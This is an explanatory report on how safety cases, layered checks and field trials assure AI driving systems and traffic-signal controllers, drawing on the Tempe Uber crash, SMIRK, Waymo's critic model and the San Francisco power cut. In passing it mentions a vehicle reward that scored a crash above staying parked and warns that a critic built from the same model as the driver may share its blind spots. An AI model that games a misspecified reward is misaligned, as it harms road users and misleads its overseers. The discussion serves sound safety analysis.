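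Testers could measure this even without an object list to edit. Manalu and colleagues erased objects from camera images so thoroughly that the models' text stopped mentioning them. A tester could erase the woman from the driving network's images, leave the checker's laser data unchanged and see whether the car brakes.

### A safety case for SimLingo

SimLingo, one of the models in the Bench2Drive comparison, is a VLA that can follow written instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for it. The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. Narrower claims are that it processes camera information properly, reaches its destination, comments on the driving situation, rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones.

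The claims about instructions come from two patterns, which are reusable templates that analysts fill in for a particular system. Both divide each claim by driving situation, and the researchers list nine: intersections, lane changes, U-turns, overtaking, speeding up, holding speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. Covering dangerous and safe instructions in all nine situations takes 18 claims. For example, one claim might be that SimLingo refuses to reverse when someone is behind the car. The claims about safe instructions are necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy all the claims about dangerous ones.

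Analysts keep dividing the claims until evidence from the system, such as its documentation or outputs, can support each one. The published procedure includes a search for supporting evidence but no explicit step for finding evidence against a claim. Such evidence exists for SimLingo, which failed about a third of the Bench2Drive routes. It also correctly answered only 34% of Chembu and colleagues' questions about what affects a car's driving, when guessing would get about 46%. However, those questions used images of real streets, and the safety case covers only the CARLA simulator.

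The two patterns cover only instructions, which belong to the intent layer. Perception has a claim but no pattern. Someone also has to label each instruction as safe or dangerous, and "overtake that bus" can be either, depending on oncoming traffic. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues leave ambiguous and malicious instructions, conflicting inputs, uncertainty and explainability for future work. Checking the commentary for accuracy is also not enough to support the claim about it, since ORION's example shows that text can match the driving without influencing it.

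### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

Waymo combines end-to-end training with readable outputs. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company published its account in December 2025, after deadly incidents involving pets had brought scrutiny.

One part of the Waymo Foundation Model quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths. The parts exchange learned features, but the model also produces descriptions of objects and road elements that other software can check.

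Waymo adapts this model into three large "teacher" models and uses them to train smaller, faster ones:

- The driver produces the car's path.
- The simulator creates traffic and sensor data for training and testing.
- The critic looks for bad driving in recordings.

When the critic flags a problem, Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the driver on them. It then tests the new driver in the simulator, where the critic checks whether the fix worked. Waymo argues that without a good critic the driver would risk "grading its own homework". But the driver and the critic come from the same foundation model, so they may share the same weaknesses.

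Suppose the driver makes 1,000 errors, 100 of them because the shared model confuses half-hidden people with vans. The critic finds 95% of the other 900 errors but only 10% of those 100, or 865 in all. After engineers fix those 865, 135 errors remain, two-thirds of them from the shared weakness. The critic would probably miss the remaining errors again, so its next report could list almost no errors. The simulator might not help either if it rarely produces half-hidden people that the driver would miss.

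The critic may well do better than this because it works from recordings, so it can use later frames, as a labeler can. It can also flag the hard braking that followed, even if it never identifies the cause. Waymo uses human experts and feedback from riders and communities too.

Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the share of errors that the critic finds. An outside auditor could estimate it from incidents that somebody else discovered, for example by counting how many of the 19 school bus incidents in Austin the critic had flagged before the schools reported them.

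## Do checks on each layer add up to a safe vehicle?

An auditor who knew how many errors Waymo's critic misses would still have to work out how those misses affect the car's safety. Engineers set out that reasoning in the safety case.

### From a label audit to a safe vehicle

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence, with the assumptions written alongside, in a format called Goal Structuring Notation. For the invented car and the woman behind the van, one branch might look like this:

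| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle avoids pedestrians within its operating limits. |
| Argument | At 20 mph it stops in about 10 meters if the brakes bite within half a second. |
| Assumption | The road is dry, and nobody steps out less than 10 meters ahead. |
| Claim | Perception finds 99% of pedestrians in time, including half-hidden ones. |
| Argument | The detector did so in recordings from streets that were not in its training data. |
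| Assumption | Those streets resemble the ones where the car will drive. |
| Claim | The labels on those recordings include nearly every pedestrian. |
| Evidence | A second team with lidar data searched a random sample of frames and found that 2 of 600 pedestrians had no label. |

The audit directly supports only the last claim. If the test streets were wide and empty, the 99% would not be relevant to a narrow street full of parked vans, even if the labels were accurate. If a pedestrian steps out 8 meters ahead, the car hits her even though both lower claims are true. Someone therefore has to estimate how often that happens and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Other branches have to cover the speed limit on the map, the forecast of her path and the dispatcher's powers.

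### The AMLAS method

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. It comes from the University of York, where Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divided the work into six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the model has to meet.
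2. Requirements: they turn these into measurable targets for performance and robustness.
3. Data: they collect separate datasets for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
4. Learning: they train several models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. Verification: people independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have never had.
6. Deployment: engineers install the model in the larger system and test it again there.

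Each stage has a template argument, which engineers fill in with their own evidence. If a result is bad, they may have to return to an earlier stage.

The guidance also suggests ways to support a claim about labels, such as having three people agree on each one or asking an expert to check a sample. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model made 30% fewer errors when three eye specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

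One example is a requirement that a detector, 50 meters from a pedestrian crossing, identify people "on or close to the crossing". A detector could meet this requirement without ever encountering someone who crosses elsewhere. AMLAS might not expose that gap, because it assumes the vehicle's safety requirements are correct and records that assumption. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify it.

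### SMIRK, a complete example in a simulator

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, and published the code, data and full safety case. SMIRK runs only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a camera model checks whether the object is a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects images that differ too much from the training data, and a few programmed rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

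SMIRK has an anomaly detector because braking for no reason can also kill people. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, but has almost no chance to counteract sudden unnecessary braking.

Borg and colleagues kept the operating limits very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h (43 mph) on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 new images, with these results:

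| Measure | Requirement | Camera model alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The camera model alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector fixed that but made misses at close range about 18 times as common. It also pushed the last measure over the 1% limit in Borg and colleagues' list of requirements. They still count that requirement as met because their test tables allow 3%.

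Almost all the additional misses involved one simulated person, a construction worker who was the only man in these images. Adding the anomaly detector raised the number of missed detections from 54 to 2,600 for him, but only from 74 to 87 for the woman. The training images contained no construction workers, so his clothes may have made him look like an anomaly. SMIRK also never reconsiders an object that it has rejected, so one wrong rejection can prevent it from braking at all. This problem is not apparent from the average miss rate of 3.2%, but it is serious for a system meant for rural roads, where people do repair work.

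The researchers then tested the whole braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in every one, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one collision, a pedestrian 20 meters ahead was running toward a car traveling at 16 meters per second (36 mph), and the car barely slowed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 meters ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3 meters per second before impact. SMIRK passed both tests because its safety requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent, so correct perception in all 25 scenarios did not ensure that the car avoided the pedestrian.

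The example leaves out much of what makes real roads difficult. The simulation had no other vehicles, so pedestrians never stepped out from behind one. The simulator supplied the labels, so the safety case does not show how to audit human labeling. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and little in the background changed except the clouds. Borg and colleagues warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

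### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

The British standards body BSI published another worked example, for a camera system that detects stop signs. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, starts with the number of stop signs a vehicle may safely miss per 1,000 miles and derives a requirement for individual video frames. When a stop sign is on the planned route within 80 meters, the detector must find it in 95% of frames. Other requirements limit false detections and cap position error at 1.2 meters.

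Hawkins then combines all three into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must also reach this score in rain, fog and glare and with damaged or partly hidden signs. Someone has to show that a detector with this score meets all three original requirements. Hawkins describes that step but gives no result. The 95% requirement also needs care, because a detector could meet it on average while missing one stop sign in 20 in every frame.

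The example shows how engineers justify imperfect data. The vehicle is meant for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany. Engineers removed signs that Britain does not use, but the data still lacks signs found in Britain and not in Germany. They also added artificial rain because the recordings contained too little real rain. In tests with artificial haze, the chosen model's score stayed above 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Anyone using that setting as an operating limit would first have to convert it into visibility in meters.

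Hawkins covers one round of development and leaves out faults in the hardware and computing platform, as well as some requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. His coverage ends with tests of the detector itself, so other parts of the safety case must address whether the car stops at a sign it has detected.

### Why five good checks may not multiply

Suppose a vehicle goes through five checks and each catches 90% of dangerous defects. If the checks are independent, the share of defects that gets past all five is

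$$0.1^5 = \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

But a defect that gets past the first check may be hard to find in general. If each later check catches such a defect only half the time, the share is

$$0.1 \times 0.5^4 = \frac{1}{160}.$$

If 1 defect in 160 remains after all the checks, that is 625 times as many as 1 in 100,000. Testing each check separately would not reveal the difference, because a later check can catch only half of the difficult defects and still catch 90% overall if it catches about 94% of the others. Even 1 in 160 could be too optimistic, since it assumes that the later checks miss different defects. If they all miss the same half of the difficult defects, 1 in 20 of all defects remains.

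The calculation also assumes that every check could find every defect. A label audit cannot find an outdated speed limit. If only the map check can find it, and that check catches 90% of such errors, 1 in 10 gets through no matter how good the other four are.

One reason for dependence is that later layers use the output of earlier ones, including any errors. If perception merges the woman and the van into one object, checks on prediction, rules and planning can all pass, because the list of objects those layers use doesn't include a pedestrian.

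The layers may also share data, tools and assumptions, which can give them the same weaknesses, just as two sensors can both perform poorly in fog. SMIRK's testers were independent of its developers and used different simulated people, but both groups relied on the same simulator. If the simulated pedestrians are easier to recognize than real ones, both sets of results overstate how well SMIRK detects pedestrians. In the BSI example, engineers began training with a network from a self-driving truck, which could pass on its weaknesses to the new detector. Hawkins and colleagues recommend more independence for more critical models, up to having a different organization do the verification, but that organization can still inherit the same mistaken requirement.

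Engineers can measure how much the checks overlap by planting defects, such as deleted labels, shifted boxes and old speed limits, and recording which checks catch each one. Out of 1,000 planted defects, about six would get through if the escape rate were 1 in 160, and probably none if it were 1 in 100,000. Showing the lower rate with 95% confidence, though, would take about 300,000 planted defects with no escapes. The method also covers only the kinds of defects that engineers think to plant.

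To check their own documents, Borg and colleagues first had reviewers look for problems separately. The overlap between the reviewers' findings helped the team estimate how much work remained. Two labeling teams can check for missing labels in much the same way.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Counting defects also misses accidents in which every part works as designed. Analysts can look for these with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that treats safety as a control problem. They first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing everyone and everything that controls the vehicle, including the software, the operator and the company, and the commands and feedback that pass between them.

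Next, they ask how each command could be unsafe. For the braking command in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, the answers might be:

| How a command can be unsafe | Braking in the test car |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed. | The software leaves an emergency to an operator who is not watching. |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous. | The software brakes hard for a false alarm with a truck close behind. |
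| It comes at the wrong time. | The software waits while it confirms the danger. |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long. | The software releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in the road. |

Finally, the analysts work out why each of these could happen. At Uber, engineers held back emergency braking to avoid false alarms and relied on the operator to step in. The company then cut the operators in each car from two to one. Each decision might look reasonable on its own. On the diagram, an analyst could see that the software relied on one person to brake and that nothing ensured this person was watching.

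STPA does not estimate how likely an accident is, and its results depend on what the analysts include in the diagram. It can still supply claims for a safety case. Yu and colleagues mention earlier work that applied STPA to Level 4 vehicles, though their own SimLingo safety case uses a different hazard analysis.

### The Tempe crash, layer by layer

The car's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and NTSB investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. The recorded data show what the software did, with time zero at the impact.

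| Seconds | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| −5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| −5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| −4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| −3.8 to −2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| −2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| −1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
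| −1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; the software holds back braking for one second |
| −0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| −0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

In the data layer, the live readings were good enough. Technicians had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, and the radar detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact. An audit of the training data could still have checked how many recordings showed people pushing bicycles across a road.

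Perception failed because the software kept reclassifying her and discarding her earlier movements.

The rules layer added the assumption that people cross at crosswalks. The software assigned no explicit goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her crossing from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Signs beside the road prohibited crossing there, but traffic rules don't reliably predict where people will walk.

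The decision layer then had 1.2 seconds left. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause in emergencies, during which the software checked the danger or the operator could take over. No alarm sounded when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the software slowed the car gradually.

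Even without the pause, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. It was about 22 meters from the point of impact when the pause began. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 meters per second squared.

In the intent layer, nothing made the car stop when its operator was no longer supervising it. She looked down toward the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she did so 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and did not look up until one second before it.

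Uber's safety management left these weaknesses in place. A camera recorded the operator, but the company rarely reviewed such recordings. According to Fortune, it had switched to one operator per car less than five months earlier. Its self-driving unit had neither a separate safety division nor a formal safety plan. None of the five layers covers decisions like these, so a safety case has to include the company as well as the car.

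### Which check would have broken the chain?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. An alarm that sounded after the operator had looked away for two seconds might therefore have been enough, but only if she then reacted correctly to a danger she had not been watching.

Better perception could have worked too. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have recognized the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But this is the company's own assessment, and because the later software included many changes, it does not show that any one of them would have been enough.

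The best evidence is for a separate emergency brake. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with the system on, using 20 variations in the pedestrian's speed and direction. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Sometimes it avoided her just by slowing down, which gave her time to walk clear.

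Volvo tested its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result could have been worse. The companies also had reasons to switch the system off. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while its own software was driving, which suggests that the companies could have solved these problems earlier.

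A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road, far from any crosswalk, could have exposed the faults in classification, prediction and braking before anyone was hurt. The test would have been cheap, but engineers who did not expect people to cross there could easily have left the scenario out of their tests as well as their software. Volvo's brake did not depend on Uber's expectations about where people cross.

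## How do the same checks apply to traffic signals and connected roads?

Most signalized intersections already have a safety device that works independently of the main software, as Volvo's emergency brake could have done in Tempe. The device does not depend on how the software chooses signal timings, so it also works when that software is AI.

### What AI does in a traffic system

A fixed-time signal follows a timetable based on past traffic. An actuated signal, the most common kind today, uses vehicle detectors and simple rules to extend or end each green light. An adaptive system keeps recalculating the timings from current or predicted traffic, often across many intersections.

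Researchers are now training signal controllers by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that some vehicle planners use. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) presents one that uses the number of vehicles in each lane and the time each green has lasted to choose which pair of traffic movements gets the next green.

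Other AI tools only give advice. Google's Green Light works out an intersection's existing signal sequence from phone movements and suggests mostly minor changes, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. City engineers decide whether to adopt the changes.

AI can also combine sensor data from several vehicles and roadside units, a technique called cooperative perception. On the street with the van, the car could receive data about the woman from a camera on a pole before its own sensors could detect her.

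### One intersection, five layers

Suppose AI controls the signals where a busy main road crosses a side street, and a vehicle detector under the side street gets stuck. If it is stuck on, the controller keeps stopping the main road for a car that isn't there, and if it is stuck off, a driver on the side street may never get a green. Software can catch this data failure by flagging a detector that has not changed for an hour while its neighbors have. The controller can then give the side street a fixed green in every cycle until a technician arrives.

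Perception can fail even if every reading is correct. A controller might estimate queues from cars that transmit their positions. If 5% of cars do so, the chance that a queue of 20 contains none of them is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%,$$

and the controller may take a long queue for an empty road. Testers can count the cars on video and compare the counts with the estimates, separately for short and long queues.

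The most important rule is that conflicting movements never have a green together:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{green}_{\text{main}}\wedge\text{green}_{\text{side}}).$$

A controller can follow this rule and still make bad decisions. Suppose 12 cars are approaching on the main road and three are waiting on the side street. Holding the main-road green for another 10 seconds adds 30 seconds to the waiting drivers' total delay, while stopping the 12 cars for 25 seconds each would add 300, so holding the green is reasonable. But if another group of cars arrives every 10 seconds, a controller making the same comparison will hold the green every time, and the three drivers will never get to go. Their wait would hardly affect the average delay, so testers also need to record the longest wait.

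The remaining layer is intent, which at an intersection means the quantity that the controller tries to minimize.

### The conflict monitor

A conflict monitor, or malfunction management unit, is a separate device in the signal cabinet. It reads the voltages on the wires to the lamps and compares them with a list of movements that may have a green at the same time. If it detects a forbidden combination, it overrides the controller and makes all the signals flash. In Texas, they should flash red in all directions, so every driver has to stop (TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*). MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from Kansas City's regional planning council, describes every intersection as having a monitor. The US manual on traffic control devices requires one, according to the copy in Roundabout Tech's *Flashing operation of traffic control signals*.

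Technicians can test this check completely. The controller that Kwesiga and colleagues built handles eight movements, which form 28 pairs. Only eight of those pairs may be green together, so a technician can force each of the other 20 and confirm that the signals start to flash. The controller's own software also blocks forbidden choices, but the monitor would still work if a bug disabled that block, as one could.

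A self-driving car's collision checker has a harder job than the monitor because it has to perceive the road, not just read voltages. But the monitor's simplicity limits what it can catch. The side-street drivers could wait at a red light all night without triggering it, because a red light doesn't conflict with any other signal.

Connected roads need an additional check because some signals broadcast their current color to vehicles. A car that receives "green" while the lamp shows red could drive into cross traffic. Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring* specifies a process that compares the broadcast with the lamps. If they differ, it stops the broadcast and makes the signals flash. The Florida Department of Transportation's *conflict monitor status* describes a similar failsafe for roadside units. Iteris specifies flashing yellow on all sides, which tells drivers to proceed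 with caution but doesn't require anyone to stop. Engineers therefore have to assess whether the flashing signals are safe, as well as whether the check works.

### What should the signal minimize?

Suppose a new timing plan saves 5 seconds for each of 900 drivers an hour and makes each of 40 pedestrians wait another 60 seconds. The net saving per hour is

$$900\times5-40\times60 = 4{,}500-2{,}400 = 2{,}100 \text{ seconds}.$$

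A controller that minimizes total delay adopts the plan. A 90-second cap on waiting would rule it out if pedestrians used to wait 45 seconds, because they would now wait 105. The city could instead give pedestrians' time more weight. The controller would then reject the plan once a second of a pedestrian's time counted for more than about 1.9 seconds of a driver's.

The controller built by Kwesiga and colleagues is rewarded only for reducing vehicle delay, so the 2,400 seconds would not count. The plan would score just as well with 400 pedestrians waiting, and a bus with 50 passengers would count the same as a car with one. Reviewers can find such gaps by arithmetic before training, as they can with the vehicle rewards that scored a crash higher than staying parked.

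A cap on waiting times also has a drawback, because it can stop a busy main road for one pedestrian. But long waits tempt people to cross on red, and delay figures do not measure that danger.

### What field trials have measured

Several studies of adaptive signals have measured crashes. *Safety Evaluation of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Kitali, 2025) covers 42 Florida intersections that switched to adaptive signals between 2013 and 2016. The researchers used 47 similar intersections without adaptive signals to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the switch. The table shows their results beside those of some earlier studies that Kitali lists.

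| State | Adaptive intersections | Change in all crashes | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 42 | −5.2% | Rear-end crashes fell 12.2%; no significant change in angle crashes |
| Virginia | 47 | −17% | No significant change in fatal and injury crashes |
| Pennsylvania | 41 | −13% | Fatal and injury crashes fell 36% |

In Florida, total crashes at intersections with adaptive signals fell by about 16% where traffic exceeded 44,000 vehicles a day and did not change at quieter ones. The overall estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. The raw average at intersections with adaptive signals fell from 32.7 crashes a year to 20.1, or 39%, while the average at the comparison sites rose slightly. After the model corrects for intersections chosen after unusually bad years and for differences in traffic and layout, the estimated reduction from the signals is only 5.2%. The gap between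 39% and 5.2% is large for such corrections to explain.

*Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (Avelar et al., 2021) found 13.3% fewer crashes with adaptive signals in Virginia. In Florida and Texas, it found no clear change except a 44% drop in rear-end crashes. According to FHWA, the US highway agency, the estimated benefits were about 25 times the costs even if the signals prevented no crashes. A city can therefore justify installing them for the time saved, without measuring their effect on safety.

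The published results for Green Light are mainly about delay. The City of Boston compared the new signal timings with the old ones and reports 21% less delay and 33% fewer unnecessary stops at one intersection, and 24% and 34% at another. At least one of these intersections was among the city's best results, so the average gain is probably smaller. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that the test intersections were chosen to avoid busy pedestrian crossings and intersecting bus and bike lanes. Seattle reversed one recommended change because it brought no net benefit, and engineers in Manchester, England, often ignored Green Light's recommendations.

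### From the simulator to the road

Learned controllers have produced larger gains in simulation. The one built by Kwesiga and colleagues cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the traffic movement, compared with well-tuned actuated signals. The controller in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) cut delay by 46.3% compared with fixed-time signals and by 34.4% compared with actuated ones. By those figures, actuated signals alone had 18% less delay than fixed-time signals, so a study that compares AI only with fixed-time signals overstates its benefit.

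Both studies simulated a single intersection. On a real street, clearing one queue faster may only lengthen the queue at the next intersection. Kwesiga and colleagues also left out right turns and did not adjust the simulator's default driver behavior to match real drivers. A controller they trained on one traffic pattern did worse when the pattern changed greatly. Training on varied patterns solved this problem in the simulator, but real roads also have crashes, closures and broken detectors.

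In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a learned controller that sets freeway speed limits rather than traffic lights. They trained it in a simulator, then fed it live sensor data without letting it change any signs, and revised it until its choices were satisfactory. In March 2024, they connected it to 67 speed-limit controllers on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee.

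US rules allow the speed limit to fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next when traffic is slowing, so the software blocks a sequence such as 70, 50, 30 but allows 70, 60, 50. Other safety guards overrode at least 2% of the 35 million decisions made in six months, or about 700,000. The learned algorithm was 14% more accurate than the previous one at warning drivers about slow traffic ahead, and it responded to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay.

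The crash rate fell by 26% in preliminary data. That figure compares one year with another and covers the whole speed-limit system, so it doesn't show how much the learning contributed.

Zhang and colleagues note that real sensor data arrive late and contain errors, whereas simulated data are immediate and exact. One remedy is to add errors during training. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes a test on a scale-model road in which a vehicle controller trained this way cut travel time through a roundabout by 5% compared with one trained on clean data.

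### When cars share what they detect

A car that receives data from another sensor has to place them correctly in space and time. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) added random errors to the vehicles' positions in a simulated test. As the typical error grew to 1 meter, average precision fell from 91 to 82 points, even though the detector had trained with such errors and used a roadside unit to correct each car's position. The correction added only about one point, because the roadside unit's position was always exact in the simulation and the network could already use it as a reference. On a real street, the roadside unit's position may also be wrong, for example if a truck has hit its pole.

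Delay also moves objects out of place. A strict test accepts a detection only if the overlap between the detected and true boxes is at least 70% of the area they cover together. If the box around a car 4.5 meters long is 1 meter too far back, the overlap is

$$\frac{4.5-1}{4.5+1} \approx 64\%,$$

and the detection fails. At 22 mph, a car moves a meter in a tenth of a second, so a delay that short can turn a perfect detection into a miss unless the receiver corrects for it. The detector in *CoST* (2025), which combines data across space and time, scored 66% on this test with a delay of a tenth of a second, using recordings from real vehicles.

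Real radio links also lose messages. *CooperScene* (2026) measured the performance of a vehicle radio standard and found that lost and late messages reduced detection accuracy even when the link had enough capacity. The losses varied as vehicles moved and competed for the channel, so a test with a constant delay would miss some of the problem. Detection scores also don't measure how the car would drive, so *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) tested complete systems on 32 routes, with and without delays and position errors, and found potential weaknesses in several key components.

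False messages are harder to handle. A digital signature can show that a message came from an authorized roadside unit, but a unit with a faulty camera can sign a false report. The car often can't check the report with its own sensors, because the message is most useful when it describes something those sensors can't detect.

One safeguard is to let shared data make the car more cautious but never less. The car would slow down for a reported pedestrian behind the van, but it would not go faster because of a report that nobody was there. A false "all clear" would then do no more harm than no message. False reports of pedestrians could still make every connected car brake at the same corner, so cars should brake gently at first. The car can also check each report once the area comes into view and stop relying on a unit that is often wrong.

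### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood in the street waiting for a response.

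*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator, counts 829 Waymo cars in the outage area. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or nearly twice per car on average. In 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a transit vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

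A small shortage of remote assistants can cause long delays. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant. Testers might find this problem by simulating the whole fleet with a limited number of assistants and hundreds of signals turned off at once, but they would not find it by testing one car at one dark signal.

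Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent. Someone may have to move certain cars first.

Waymo can now alert its fleet to a regional outage so that the cars don't have to ask for help at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes much of the demand on remote staff, but only if the alert reaches the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage also knocked out cellular networks, so testers should include a case in which the traffic signals and the phone network fail together.

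The change also removes a human check, so Waymo needs evidence that its cars cross dark intersections safely without one. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that its cars made the 7,000 crossings without incident. If the crossings were all comparable, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 2,300 leads to an incident. But remote staff had confirmed some of them, so the figure does not apply directly to cars crossing without human confirmation.

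During a fire that evening, the city also sent companies messages to avoid the area, but a Waymo still blocked a fire unit. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not commit to feeding such messages directly into its software, KQED reported.

### Road traffic under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. Vehicles come mainly under separate approval law. The duties for high-risk traffic systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027.

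The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, classify AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk. They exclude platforms that only analyze traffic flow and do not directly trigger changes. Advice like Green Light's would probably fall outside the category because engineers make the changes themselves. The draft also limits the category to road authorities and operators that a member state has identified as critical, so the same signal software could be high-risk in one city but not in another.

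The July regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A signal controller could therefore qualify because of what happens when it fails, even if its purpose is only to reduce delay. A company could still argue that the controller falls outside the first test, since the regulation's preamble says that performance optimization alone is not a safety function.

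Under the draft guidelines, assessors should consider backup systems that could prevent harm. A conflict monitor is one such system because it would stop the controller from showing conflicting greens. But it would not stop the controller from making an ambulance wait in a long queue, and the draft lists obstruction of emergency services as one danger of a failed traffic control system.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay there without new certification unless their design changes significantly. If engineers regularly retrain a controller on new traffic data, someone will have to decide when retraining counts as a significant design change.

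## Which of these checks do regulators require?

Most of the newer rules for self-driving vehicles require evidence about how the whole vehicle drives, an audit of its manufacturer, and reports on what happens after release, but they do not require a separate check of each layer.

The European Union and Japan use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. The United States and Canada use self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the safety standards and regulators intervene later if the vehicles do not.

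### One set of UN rules in two legal forms

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for ADSs from Level 3 up, in two votes, one for each treaty the rules fall under. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members generally accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no mutual recognition. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case under Regulation 185, while a designated assessor may do so under GTR 26.

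Regulation 185 should take effect around January 30, 2027, because a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30 gave member countries six months to object. More than a fifth of the 62 members, or at least 13, would have to object to stop it, and the June vote was unanimous. Press reports disagree about when the rules take effect. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) quotes an official who expected January 2027, while UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about a month after the vote.

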